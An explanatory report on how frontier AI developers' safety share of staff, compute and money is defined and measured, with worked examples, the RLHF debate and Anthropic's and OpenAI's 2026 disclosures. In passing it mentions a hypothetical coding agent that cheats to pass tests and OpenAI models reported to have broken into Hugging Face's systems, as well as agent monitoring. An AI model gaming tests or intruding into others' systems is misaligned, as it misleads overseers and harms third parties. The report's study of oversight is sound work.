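# How much of their staff, compute and money frontier AI developers devote to safety

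## What a safety share is a share of

Frontier AI developers are companies that train AI models at or near the limit of current ability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. A developer's safety share is the fraction of a stated total of staff, computing power or money that it spends on keeping its models from causing harm. The total can cover the whole company or only its research side. Published figures often leave the total out, and without it a percentage can mean several different things.

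People want to know the safety share so they can check developers' promises, compare companies, and write rules. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that companies regularly report how they divide their computing power and that outside auditors check the reports, since almost any limit on AI research would be hard to enforce without audited reports. The evidence so far is piecemeal. Developers have disclosed a few figures. Outsiders count safety staff and safety papers, score companies' policies, and go through grant records. Other writers compare AI with older industries such as nuclear power and aviation, or build economic models of what the share should be.

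### The companies and what outsiders can see of them

"Frontier" is a loose term in ordinary use. An analysis of a bill for the California State Assembly describes frontier models as the largest and most powerful AI systems. The resulting law, SB 53, is more precise. Its text, available in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetical operations, including later rounds of training. Anyone who has trained such a model, or has started to, is a frontier developer. A "large" frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, together with its affiliates. Because fixed thresholds age quickly, the law requires a state department to review the definitions every year from 2027.

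*AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, uses a shorter list, covering only the five largest frontier developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. The last three are parts of much larger companies, so their safety share depends on whether it is measured against the developer or the whole company. Google DeepMind's safety researchers, for example, are a far smaller share of Google's staff than of Google DeepMind's.

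Of the three resources, people are the easiest for an outsider to count, but it is still hard to count them well. A developer knows from its own records who works for it and on which team, while outsiders have to piece this together from public information. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* offers a database with staff numbers and a daily archive of the jobs that Anthropic and OpenAI advertise. An advertisement for a safety researcher doesn't show how many the company already has. Many people also divide their time, so careful counts use full-time equivalents, in which two half-time researchers count as one. Only the company can supply good data on how its staff divide their time. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, a proposal for tracking how far AI has taken over AI research, includes researchers' use of their time among the things companies should record. It also says that some of its measures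 may be too sensitive to publish, in which case companies could share them only with governments or auditors.

Compute, the field's word for the use of AI chips, is harder to observe. It is measured in chip-hours, where one chip-hour is one chip running for one hour. Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert them to a standard chip, usually Nvidia's H100. Epoch AI does this by comparing how many simple (8-bit) operations per second each chip is rated to perform. The H100 is rated at 1,979 trillion and Amazon's Trainium2 at 1,299 trillion, so an hour on a Trainium2 counts as about two-thirds of an H100-hour.

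Virtually all the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic use belong to cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Outsiders can estimate the number of chips from data-centre electricity, cloud bills and chip sales, as Epoch AI does. But finding out what the chips were used for requires the developer's own records of which team ran which job, and developers seldom publish anything drawn from those records. Anthropic acknowledged in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which includes some of its internal figures, that "the world can't see what's going on inside AI labs."

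Spending is better documented, but mostly at companies that sell shares to the public. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) could include two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, because both had to disclose their research spending on compute before listing in Hong Kong in January 2026. Epoch AI had to rely on press reports for OpenAI's 2024 spending. Those reports divided it into training, research and inference (running finished models), so they don't show how much went to safety.

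A share of spending can also differ from a share of computation. Denain and Wu point out that research experiments waste more chip time than a big training run, because jobs fail, programmers stop to debug, and chips sit idle between runs. A dollar spent on experiments therefore buys fewer operations than a dollar spent on a big training run. Since much safety research consists of small experiments, its share of operations performed could well be lower than its share of the cloud bill.

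### What the staff and the chips are doing

Safety research is research meant to reduce harm from AI systems. The team descriptions on Anthropic's *Research* page give a fair idea of its range. An alignment team studies the risks of models and looks for ways to keep future ones "helpful, honest, and harmless". More generally, alignment means getting a model to pursue what its developers and users intend. An interpretability team studies how language models work internally. A "frontier red team" stress-tests models to find the full extent of their abilities, including dangerous ones, and a societal impacts team studies how AI affects people. The page also lists an economics team, whose work only some readers would count as safety.

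Safeguards are protections that run continuously on models already in use, whether by customers or inside the company. A misuse classifier, for example, is a smaller model that reads requests and flags the dangerous ones. Other safeguards monitor AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes two such systems at Anthropic. One checks an agent's action before the agent takes it, and can block it. The other checks finished work and sends the most worrying cases to human reviewers. Both systems use staff and chips for safety, but they are operations rather than research. A company with many customers needs a lot of this work even if it does no safety research.

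Capabilities work enables models to do more, or to do the same things better or more cheaply. It is the main work of a frontier developer's researchers. Its border with safety research is disputed because a method that makes a model more obedient may also make it a better product. Westover and Sheffield (2026) say in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* that the boundaries are too fuzzy for any classification to track exactly which work ends up improving capabilities.

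Research compute is all the compute a developer uses to develop models. It includes the final training runs of released models, smaller-scale experiments, the generation of artificial training data, and the training of models that the company never releases. Denain and Wu found that final training runs took only a minority of spending on research compute at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai. The same amount of safety work will therefore be a much smaller share of research compute than of the compute used for final training runs.

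Inference means running a finished model, whether for customers or for the developer's own staff and agents. Internal use makes the category awkward. When an AI agent inside the company writes code for an alignment experiment, the chips are doing inference, but the purpose is safety research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) sorts internal inference by its purpose. Its proposed disclosure has separate entries for serving customers, safeguard classifiers, capabilities research, other research, and idle chips (spares, machines under repair, and new racks not yet in service). Anything that improves capabilities at all goes under capabilities, even if it also helps safety.

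Under that last rule, a project that serves both purposes doesn't count toward safety at all. A company that classified the same project by its main purpose might count all of it as safety.

### One invented company

Every share has a numerator, the thing being counted, and a denominator, the total it is divided by. An invented company with 5,000 staff shows how much the choice of each matters. It has 1,500 researchers, 150 of whom do safety research. Another 100 staff, who are not researchers, run safeguards. Research uses 45 percent of the company's compute, and safety research gets 6 percent of research compute. Safeguards use a further 5 percent of all compute.

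| What counts as safety | Out of what total | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| 150 safety researchers | 5,000 staff | 3% |
| 150 safety researchers | 1,500 researchers | 10% |
| 150 safety researchers and 100 safeguards staff | 5,000 staff | 5% |
| Compute for safety research | Research compute | 6% |
| Compute for safety research | All compute | 2.7% |
| Compute for safety research and safeguards | All compute | 7.7% |

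The 2.7 percent is 6 percent of 45 percent, and adding the 5 percent for safeguards gives 7.7 percent. All six rows describe the same company on the same day. Its press office could correctly announce that a tenth of its researchers work on safety, and a critic could correctly reply that safety research gets less than 3 percent of its compute.

The numerator and denominator of a safety share must have the same scope. Suppose a journalist learns that 250 people at the company work on safety and that it has 1,500 researchers. Dividing one by the other gives almost 17 percent, but this is not a share of any group, because 100 of the 250 are not among the 1,500. Matching the two is not always possible. When Denain and Wu checked how much one family of video models affected their result for MiniMax, they could subtract the cost of training those models from the numerator but could not remove the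 research behind them from the denominator. They warned that the resulting ratio was too low.

The staff and compute rows also give different shares. The company's safety researchers are 10 percent of its researchers but use 6 percent of its research compute, a little over half as much per head as their colleagues. This could mean that management gives them too little compute, but it could equally mean that their work needs less. Anthropic made the second point about its own figures, according to IT之家, cautioning that safety research usually takes less compute than training frontier models, so a share of compute does not reflect the whole safety effort.

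A share of money combines the shares of staff and compute, in proportions that depend on what the company spends on each. If the invented company put 80 percent of its budget into compute and 20 percent into staff, and a safety researcher cost the same as the average employee, safety research would get about 2.8 percent of the money (0.8 × 2.7 plus 0.2 × 3). If safety researchers cost twice the average, the figure would rise to about 3.4 percent, even with the same staff and the same division of compute.

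The totals in the table are less certain than they look. "All compute" could include idle chips or leave them out. If a tenth of the invented company's chips are idle, safety research has 2.7 percent of all its chips but 3 percent of those in use. The total also depends on whether it includes chips that run the company's models but that the company doesn't control. Cloud companies sell access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on their own platforms, and Epoch AI estimates that including or excluding this compute may change its figures for the two developers by around 10 to 25 percent. Adding a quarter to the invented company's total would lower safety research's share from 2.7 percent to about 2.2 percent.

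Headcounts have a similar weakness. If 60 of the 150 safety researchers spend half their time on other research, the company has the equivalent of 120 full-time safety researchers, and its safety share falls from 10 percent to 8 percent.

The date of a safety share also matters, because these companies grow so fast. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI committed to spending roughly three times as much on compute in 2026 as in 2025. If the invented company doubles its compute in a year and gives all the new chips to training and customers, safety research keeps every chip it had, but its share of all compute falls from 2.7 percent to 1.35 percent. A safety team's share can fall even while it gains chips, so a company that reports only the growth of its safety budget has not said whether the share rose or fell.

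## Telling safety work from capabilities work

The example assumed that the invented company has 150 safety researchers. At a real company, someone has to decide which projects count as safety, and for now that is mostly the developer itself. The decision can change the safety share as much as the choice of denominator. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, objects that the European Commission's AI Office has to enforce the EU's AI Act using definitions of frontier safety that come partly from the companies. She suggests a public taxonomy that would make companies' choices visible without dictating them.

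Companies have a reason to count too much of their work as safety. But even someone classifying it honestly would struggle with work that improves both safety and capabilities. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method used to train ChatGPT.

### Training on human feedback

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people pick the better of two answers from a model, over many pairs. Researchers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices, then train the original model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. The method appeals to alignment researchers because people can often recognise good behaviour that they couldn't specify in advance.

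Paul Christiano developed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as alignment research, writing about the idea in 2015 and starting work on it at OpenAI in 2017. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) recalls that most machine-learning researchers he spoke to before then thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements. By 2019 his colleagues had finished a first project on language models. The team then refined the method until it seemed ready for products. Some members began using it in products, and that effort became a separate team. OpenAI trained ChatGPT with RLHF and released it in November 2022, and the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January 2023.

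Christiano still defends the work. He argues that the simplest plausible plans for alignment have people judge what a model does, perhaps with AI help, and train the model towards what they approve of. The basic version had to work before anyone could properly study where it fails. More ambitious plans, in which AI systems help people judge work too hard to judge alone, need many of the same parts.

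Christiano also doubts that the research sped up AI much. Companies could have got nearly the same commercial benefit from imitation learning, in which a model copies examples of good answers, and they would eventually have adopted RLHF anyway. Safety researchers are a small part of the field and aren't trying to speed it up. His "wild guess" is that his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI accelerated AI progress by a few tenths of a percent between 2017 and 2020, and brought powerful AI closer by a few days.

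Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, objected in the comments. He argued that RLHF was almost the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and that it removed an obstacle that had kept chatbots from being good products. He compared ChatGPT's effect to an extra $10 billion of investment in capabilities. Christiano replied that OpenAI's models had improved greatly since GPT-3, that ChatGPT was much easier for the public to use, and that training on good sample dialogues would have had a very similar effect.

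The evidence on what RLHF itself had added was weak. Christiano had seen comparisons of two earlier OpenAI models in which text-davinci-003, trained with RLHF, was better than its predecessor, text-davinci-002, by a real but modest margin. But a commenter in the same thread pointed out that OpenAI seems to have trained text-davinci-002 on the answers that human reviewers rated highest. If so, both models had learned from human feedback, and the comparison could show only what the reinforcement learning added. Another commenter noted that the models' underlying training data might also have differed.

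Habryka's evidence was Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which became notorious in early 2023 for its aggression towards users. He called it "economically unviable" and took it as a sign of what companies would have had without RLHF. But he relied on a guess by the pseudonymous writer Gwern about how Microsoft had trained the chatbot.

Habryka and Christiano disagreed less once they gave numbers. Habryka guessed that the world would invest $200 billion to $500 billion in AI in 2023, which would make his $10 billion an increase of 2 to 5 percent. Christiano was willing to accept that. He thought that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed very powerful AI by one to four weeks. Habryka thought the release had brought it roughly 8 to 16 weeks closer, because he expected an unusually large share of the new money to go straight into building such systems. These are guesses by two well-informed people,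 and no one has measured the effect. Both accept that a piece of alignment research advanced capabilities, but they disagree about how much.

Another commenter argued that if companies would have developed RLHF anyway, as Christiano said in his defence, then his work did no good for safety either. Christiano answered that doing things sooner, and in a different way, matters a lot. That seems right, but his work also brought forward whatever harm RLHF did by advancing capabilities.

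### Other work near the line

Interpretability can be hard to classify as safety or capabilities work. It could reveal that a model is concealing something, and customers don't pay for it, but understanding how a model works may also help someone build a better one. The researcher Daniel Tan speculated in May 2026 that companies have alignment research they can never publish because it is too closely related to their secrets about post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into a useful assistant. If he is right, counts of published papers will omit some of the work that is hardest to classify.

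Dangerous-capability tests check whether a model could, for example, help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network. They don't make the model safer by themselves. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026), an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, distinguishes safety progress (getting better at developing new capabilities safely) from risk evaluation (tracking and forecasting how dangerous a development is) and capability restraint (holding development back when safety requires it). The tests belong to risk evaluation. Restraint would hardly appear in the share of resources devoted to safety, since deciding not to train a model uses no compute.

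Safety tests can help developers make models more capable. To learn what a model could do if misused, testers have to work out how to get its best performance, which product teams also want to know. A hard set of test problems can also become a training target. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that large developers set up to share safety practices, recommends in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) an appropriate separation of duties between the teams that assess models and the teams that develop them. This is meant to keep assessments objective, but separate teams would also make the staff and compute used for testing easier to count.

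Monitoring for misuse has a clearer safety purpose, though it can depend heavily on capabilities. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that adds a short instruction after each answer from Anthropic's model Claude, telling it to reflect on whether the conversation is safe. Claude then names the type of harm, if any, assigns a priority for human review, and explains its assessment in one sentence. With Claude Fable 5, the method caught 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94 percent of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1 percent.

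The same model holds the conversation and assesses it, so the assessments improve as Anthropic's models do. They also take little compute, because the model has already processed the conversation and only has to read one more instruction and write a few words. A company that replaced a compute-intensive separate classifier with this method could improve its monitoring while the share of its compute used for safety fell.

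Cybersecurity covers at least two different activities. One is protecting the company's models from theft, which keeps dangerous models away from criminals and hostile governments but also protects the company's most valuable property. Another is training models to find flaws in software, which helps defenders repair them and attackers exploit them. Zhang and colleagues point out that better coding, reasoning and autonomy make each new model more useful to malicious users. They cite a campaign that Anthropic reported in late 2025, in which suspected state-sponsored attackers used its coding tool to try to break into about thirty organisations. A developer could describe training a model to find software flaws as defensive cybersecurity and count it as safety, even though the training would also make the model more capable.

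Content moderation, which stops a model from producing material such as hate speech or sexual content, is mostly a commercial necessity. A large company with a brand to protect would pay for moderation even if it had no interest in the wider risks of AI. Habryka thought the biggest problem with earlier chatbots was that they were hard to control, including hard to keep from saying controversial things.

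### Four ways to draw the line

People who argue about these cases tend to use one of four tests, often without saying which.

One test counts work as safety if the people doing it are trying to reduce harm. This test includes RLHF research, but outsiders can't check motives, and good motives don't guarantee useful work. Christiano himself rejects the idea that studying or improving RLHF is automatically alignment research. He wants an argument that a project addresses an important way AI could fail.

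One test goes by the team's name and counts work as safety work if a safety team does it. This is by far the easiest test for an outsider to apply, since team names appear in job advertisements and staff profiles. It is also the easiest for a company to manipulate, because the company can simply rename a team. Even without manipulation, the results can be odd. When some of OpenAI's researchers took RLHF into products and became a separate team, their work could have changed category although the method was the same.

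One way to draw the line is by the effect on capabilities. Work then counts as safety work only if it does little or nothing to make models more capable, whatever the motive. Dean and Larsen apply a strict version of this test in their proposed disclosures. Their capabilities category includes experiments to improve algorithms and data, generating and filtering data, training more capable models, and internal inference to support any of these. The test is hard to apply because effects are often unclear until years later. In 2017, for example, hardly anyone could have said what RLHF would do for chatbots.

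The profit test counts work as safety work only if the company would not have done it for commercial reasons. This is the most demanding test, and it is meant to isolate what a company gives up for safety. But it depends on what the company would have done in other circumstances, which no accounts record. Also, if customers and courts begin to punish unsafe products, more safety work becomes profitable and stops counting, even as the amount of it grows.

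The table gives a rough idea of which work would count as safety under each test. Several entries are open to argument.

| Work | Intent | Team's name | Effect on capabilities | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early RLHF research at OpenAI | Counts | Counts | Doesn't count | Disputed |
| Interpretability | Counts | Counts | Mostly counts | Mostly counts |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Counts | Counts | Mostly counts | Partly counts |
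| Monitoring for misuse | Counts | Counts | Counts | Partly counts |
| Protecting models from theft | Partly counts | Doesn't count (security team) | Counts | Doesn't count |
| Training models to find software flaws | Depends on the project | Depends on the company | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |
| Content moderation | Partly counts | Counts | Counts | Doesn't count |

Only interpretability, testing for dangerous capabilities and monitoring for misuse fit reasonably well as safety work under all four tests. A company whose safety staff mostly work on content moderation could report a large safety share under the effect test and a very small one under the profit test. The effect test is probably best for a regulator who wants to slow AI down, and the profit test for someone who wants to know what a company sacrifices. The team's name may be good enough for describing who works on what, as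 long as the company explains what each team does.

### Safety benchmarks that track capability

Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tried to base the effect test on data. They used benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for scoring models, to check whether models' scores on safety benchmarks rise with their general ability.

They first needed a single number for general ability. They took the scores of dozens of models on many ordinary benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, put the scores on a common scale, and computed the first principal component. This is the weighted sum of the scores that captures as much as possible of the variation between models. If b₁, b₂ and so on are a model's scaled scores, its capabilities score is

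c = w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + … + wₙbₙ

with the same weights for every model. Because a model that is good at one of these benchmarks is usually good at the others, one number summarises them fairly well.

They then correlated the models' capabilities scores with their scores on each safety benchmark. A correlation near 1 means that more capable models almost always score as safer. A correlation near 0 means that capability is a poor predictor of the safety score, and a negative correlation means that more capable models tend to score as less safe.

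Scores on many safety benchmarks correlated highly with both general capabilities and training compute. These benchmarks included MT-Bench, which scores the quality of chat answers; ETHICS, which tests moral judgement; and TruthfulQA, which uses questions that invite popular misconceptions. Measures of sycophancy and of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules) did not correlate highly with capability. On WMDP, a test of knowledge that could help someone make weapons, more capable models scored as less safe because they knew more.

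Ren and colleagues concluded that a developer could train a bigger model, score higher on the safety benchmarks that correlate highly with general capabilities, and present this as progress on safety. They called this "safetywashing". They proposed defining AI safety research as work on goals that are empirically separable from general capabilities.

The finding is a good reason to distrust a rising safety score as evidence of safety work, but it is less useful for deciding which projects count as safety. The correlations were measured across a set of models available by 2024, and they don't show the effect of any one project. Someone could make a model more truthful without improving its mathematics, even though the two scores usually rise together. The scores could also rise together because the developers with the most compute do the most safety training. And a false answer can do the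 same harm whether or not a bigger model would have avoided it.

A safety measure can improve with a model's general ability and still need safety work that would not happen by itself. The self-assessment system that Zhang and colleagues describe is an example. It becomes more accurate as the model becomes more capable, which Anthropic presents as an advantage, but a strict requirement that safety work be separable from capabilities work would count against it. However capable the model is, engineers still have to build the system and people have to read its reports. Zhang and colleagues say that since June 2026 the system has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed.

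### A definition for limiting compute

By late 2026, Westover and Sheffield were proposing to slow AI progress by limiting the compute that companies spend on improving capabilities, through either laws or voluntary commitments. Such a limit needs a standard definition of "capabilities activities", and they set three requirements for it. First, cutting the compute spent on these activities should substantially slow AI progress. Second, the cut should still have this effect if companies relabel or rearrange their work to get around the limit. Third, reasonable experts should mostly agree on whether a given activity counts, even when they disagree about how much it helps capabilities.

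They point out that one very simple definition, which counts everything an AI company does as capabilities work, meets all three requirements. They make exceptions so that companies can use their remaining compute to improve safety, and because giving outsiders access to a model makes power less concentrated and lets more people know what the model can do.

The exceptions therefore include "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development". Interpretability research on a finished model could plausibly be narrow safety, while a new training method that makes models both more honest and more capable would not be. Narrow product development should cover building an app around a finished model, but not improving the model itself. Westover and Sheffield are willing to drop either exception, or both, if it makes the definition too hard to apply.

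Serving customers is the other large use of compute that a limit of this kind can exempt, but the exemption leaves a loophole because a company can train its next model on its customers' conversations. Dean and Larsen therefore list customer use that feeds back into capabilities as a separate entry, which includes conversations the company paraphrases before training on them.

Their wording also shows how hard it is to avoid a judgement of degree. Their rule counts any gain in capabilities, but their category for other research allows "minimal" effects. They admit that a precise definition is hard to give, but think the exact line matters little as long as a company can't use the exempt compute to make large capability gains.

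Westover and Sheffield would rather count too much work as capabilities than too little. If a project that speeds up AI is wrongly placed in an exempt category, the limit doesn't restrain it, and the company has a reason to move more work there. If a harmless project is counted as capabilities, the company loses some of its allowance. This preference is sensible for a limit on AI progress, but it puts research that helps both safety and capabilities at a disadvantage, because that research would have to compete with ordinary capabilities work for a restricted supply of chips. It also makes any safety share calculated this way a low estimate.

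They also regard activities that use little compute as negligible. This is mostly reasonable for a limit on total compute, because a project that uses a thousandth of a company's chips can't change the total by more than a thousandth, however it is classified. But ideas that take little compute can have large effects. Habryka thought that turning GPT-3.5 into ChatGPT had not taken much compute, yet he compared the effects of that step to $10 billion of investment. A limit on compute would do little to stop the next such idea, although it would restrict how much compute a company could use to develop it further.

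Two projects at the invented company show how the definition changes its safety share. In the first, the alignment team retrains a coding agent that has learned to pass tests by cheating. The retraining uses 2 percent of the company's research compute and makes the agent both more honest and better at programming. The work is safety research judged by its intent or the team's name, but it clearly improves the product, so someone who prefers to over-count capabilities would classify it as capabilities work. Safety research would then fall from 6 percent of research compute to 4 percent.

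In the other project, 40 interpretability researchers look for signs of deception inside a finished model. They use 0.1 percent of research compute, and their results might give other teams ideas for better training. Counting this project as capabilities work would lower the safety share of research compute only from 6 percent to 5.9 percent, so Westover and Sheffield can reasonably ignore it. But it would also reduce the number of safety researchers from 150 to 110, or from 10 percent to 7.3 percent of the company's 1,500 researchers.

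## What developers disclose about compute for safety

Anthropic estimated that about 6 percent of its research compute went to safety research from 13 to 20 July 2026, the same share that safety researchers used in the invented company. It published the estimate on 17 September 2026, along with measurements of how much of its research is done by AI and how well it oversees its AI agents.

Anthropic measured compute partly because outsiders could eventually check it. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes the company calling compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process". Days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on AI developers to slow down together. The company expects its figures to change if they do.

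### What Anthropic counted

The share is a fraction of research compute. This presumably includes compute for training new models, because when Anthropic warned against reading too much into the share, it compared the needs of safety research with those of frontier training.

According to IT之家, Anthropic called its estimate conservative because the numerator excluded work that improves both safety and capabilities, as well as the compute that runs its safety classifiers. The first exclusion is close to the strict rule that Dean and Larsen proposed two months later.

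Counting the classifiers as safety could make a large difference. In a hypothetical company disclosure by Dean and Larsen, research with minimal effects on capabilities gets 4 percent of all compute, capabilities research gets 64 percent, and safeguard classifiers get another 4 percent. If all the first category is safety research, safety gets just under 6 percent of research compute (4 out of 68). Including the classifiers would double safety compute. These are not Anthropic's numbers, but they reasonably illustrate how a company with many customers could use as many chips for safeguards as for safety research.

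The size of the other exclusion is harder to guess. If Anthropic spent another 6 percent of its research compute on projects that serve both purposes, classifying projects by intent would put its safety share at 12 percent.

The sorting itself also introduces error. Park (2026), in *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, a summary for Korean programmers, writes that for outsiders to check the figure, they would need the category definitions and someone would have to rerun the classifier on a random sample. An automated classifier therefore seems to have sorted the jobs. This is sensible for a very large number of jobs, but small mistakes matter more when the category is small. If the classifier wrongly labelled 2 percent of the capabilities compute as safety, those mistakes would make up almost a third of the reported 6 percent. If it missed a tenth of the safety compute, the reported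 share would be too low by less than one percentage point.

Anthropic also gave a figure of 12 percent, which the press reported in two ways. IT之家 and Park wrote that safety research got about 12 percent of the compute used for AI-led research. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) says that AI-led research took about 12 percent of research compute. The first reading is more likely to be right, because it appears in both of the early, more detailed accounts.

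On that reading, AI-led research used at most about half of Anthropic's research compute. Safety projects got 12 percent of the compute for AI-led research, so if it had used more than half, those projects alone would have come to more than 6 percent of the total. If it used a quarter, for example, safety research got 12 percent of that quarter and 4 percent of the rest, which averages to 6 percent. Safety's share may be higher in AI-led research because safety researchers hand more of their work to AI agents than their colleagues do, or because the largest training runs, which are mostly capabilities work, don't count as AI-led.

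Safety's overall share of research compute could rise without anyone deciding to favour safety. If AI-led research grew from a quarter of research compute to half, and safety kept 12 percent of the compute for AI-led research and 4 percent of the rest, its overall share would rise from 6 to 8 percent. This is a real possibility, because AI's role in Anthropic's research is growing fast. By the company's own index, which counts tasks and not compute, its model Claude led 26 percent of AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February.

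### What one week can show

A company's use of research compute can change a lot from week to week, mainly because large training runs start and stop. Suppose a training run uses 40 percent of research compute and safety research uses 6 percent. The run ends, and the company lends those chips for a week to the teams that serve customers. Research compute falls to 60 percent of its previous level, so safety research's share rises to 10 percent even though it uses the same chips as before. If other capabilities teams had taken over the training run's chips, the share would have stayed at 6 percent.

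Data from a single week therefore can't show whether a company gives safety an average of 5 percent or 8 percent of its research compute, or whether that share is changing. They are better evidence of the share's rough size. A company that gave safety a third of its research compute over a year would report 6 percent only in a very unusual week.

Publishing figures regularly would solve most of this and prevent a company from choosing a flattering week. Dean and Larsen suggest a disclosure every two weeks. IT之家 reports that Anthropic hopes to keep publishing its figures but regards the measurements as prototypes. It also reports that comparisons between developers still need a common method and independent checks.

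### OpenAI's 20 percent

In August 2026, OpenAI published a figure for the compute overhead of its safety monitoring. The company had introduced new monitoring for its riskiest work and paused some of its training after its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that the monitoring adds about 20 percent to the compute used by the work it covers, and that OpenAI has said it won't bill customers for the extra compute.

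The 20 percent is an overhead. If a training job costs 100 chip-hours, monitoring it costs another 20, and monitoring is then 20 out of 120 chip-hours, or 16.7 percent of the total for that job. Its share of all OpenAI's compute depends on how much of the company's work the system covers. If the covered work is a fraction f of all compute before monitoring, then

monitoring's share of all compute = 0.2f ÷ (1 + 0.2f)

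| Part of other compute that is monitored | Monitoring's share of all compute |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1.0% |
| 25% | 4.8% |
| 50% | 9.1% |
| 100% | 16.7% |

The last row is surely too high, because the system covers only the riskiest work. That work could still be a large part of the total, since training the newest models can occupy many chips.

Monitoring is also a safeguard rather than research. It may stop an agent from doing harm, but it doesn't by itself teach anyone how to build an agent that wouldn't try. Compute for monitoring also rises with the amount of dangerous training. If OpenAI ran twice as much of that training, it would use twice as much compute to monitor it, and its compute for safety would go up even though the company was no more careful.

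Anthropic's 6 percent excludes its classifiers, and OpenAI's 20 percent consists entirely of monitoring, so the figures don't show that OpenAI does more for safety than Anthropic. OpenAI's 20 percent is unrelated to its 2023 promise to devote 20 percent of its compute to alignment research.

### Turning a share into a number of chips

The share of compute a developer devotes to safety is a poor measure of how much work its safety team can do, because some developers have far more compute than others. Epoch AI's estimates allow a rough conversion from shares to amounts of compute.

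The estimate for OpenAI is the firmest for a company that rents its chips, because OpenAI has disclosed the electrical power of the data centres it uses. The figure was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI uses sales data to infer which Nvidia chips OpenAI probably added each year, divides the power among them according to how much each type of server draws, and converts the result to H100s. This gives the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025. A second method, based on OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion, gives 1.64 million.

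The estimate for Anthropic rests on weaker evidence. It starts from a memo in which OpenAI, which may be biased as a rival, told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of power capacity. Anthropic also reportedly spent only 42 percent as much as OpenAI on cloud compute in 2025, which is low for a company with about three quarters of OpenAI's capacity. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have added most of its chips late in the year or may pay less for them. However, a single Amazon campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, held the equivalent of about 470,000 H100s, which supports a high estimate.

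It is difficult to work out what share of their parent companies' chips Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs use. Google and Meta use many of their chips for things like recommending videos and choosing advertisements, and Google rents others out.

The next table applies Anthropic's 6 percent to all five developers, on the assumption that each uses half its compute for research. Epoch AI found that OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between research and inference in 2025, and more than half of Anthropic's compute spending that year went to research and training. The half is an assumption for the other three developers, and the 6 percent is an assumption for every developer except Anthropic.

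| Developer | Compute, end of 2025, in H100s (90% range) | 6% of research compute, if research is half of the total |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19 million) | 52,000 (38,000–66,000) |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million (1.01–2.55 million) | 47,000 (30,000–76,000) |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million (0.84–1.72 million) | 36,000 (25,000–52,000) |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million (0.61–1.64 million) | 30,000 (18,000–49,000) |
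| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million (0.55–0.70 million) | 18,000 (17,000–21,000) |

The ranges in the last column reflect only the uncertainty about total compute. Even so, the same share would give OpenAI's safety researchers almost three times as many chips as SpaceXAI's. OpenAI could match Anthropic's quantity by giving safety about 4 percent of its research compute.

Based on the table, OpenAI's monitoring system would need the equivalent of about 87,000 H100s if it covered a quarter of the company's compute at the end of 2025. A 6 percent share would provide 52,000 for safety research, so a developer's safeguards could easily need more chips than its safety research does.

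Anthropic's 6 percent is for July 2026, when it had many more chips than in December. Epoch AI's list of recent findings, *Our latest work*, puts the growth of the company's compute spending at fourfold a year, or a doubling every six months. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites reports that Anthropic's compute spending would double from about $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $6 billion in the second. If its computing power also doubled between December and July, it had the equivalent of about 2.4 million H100s in July.

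But research may no longer have been getting half of Anthropic's chips, because serving customers also takes chips and the company's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. If research got between 40 and 60 percent of the total in July, safety research had the equivalent of 57,000 to 86,000 H100s. Epoch AI's uncertainty about the starting point widens this range to between 40,000 and 120,000. The doubling is also uncertain, so the true number could be outside that range.

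Reported compute spending is $6 billion a quarter, with 40 to 60 percent of it for research. Six percent of research compute would therefore cost $144 million to $216 million a quarter, or $11 million to $17 million a week. This assumes that chips used for safety research cost the same as other chips.

These are large quantities by the standards of a few years ago. At the end of 2023, all of OpenAI's compute, for both research and customers, was equivalent to about 103,000 H100s. Anthropic's safety researchers probably had more than half that amount in the summer of 2026.

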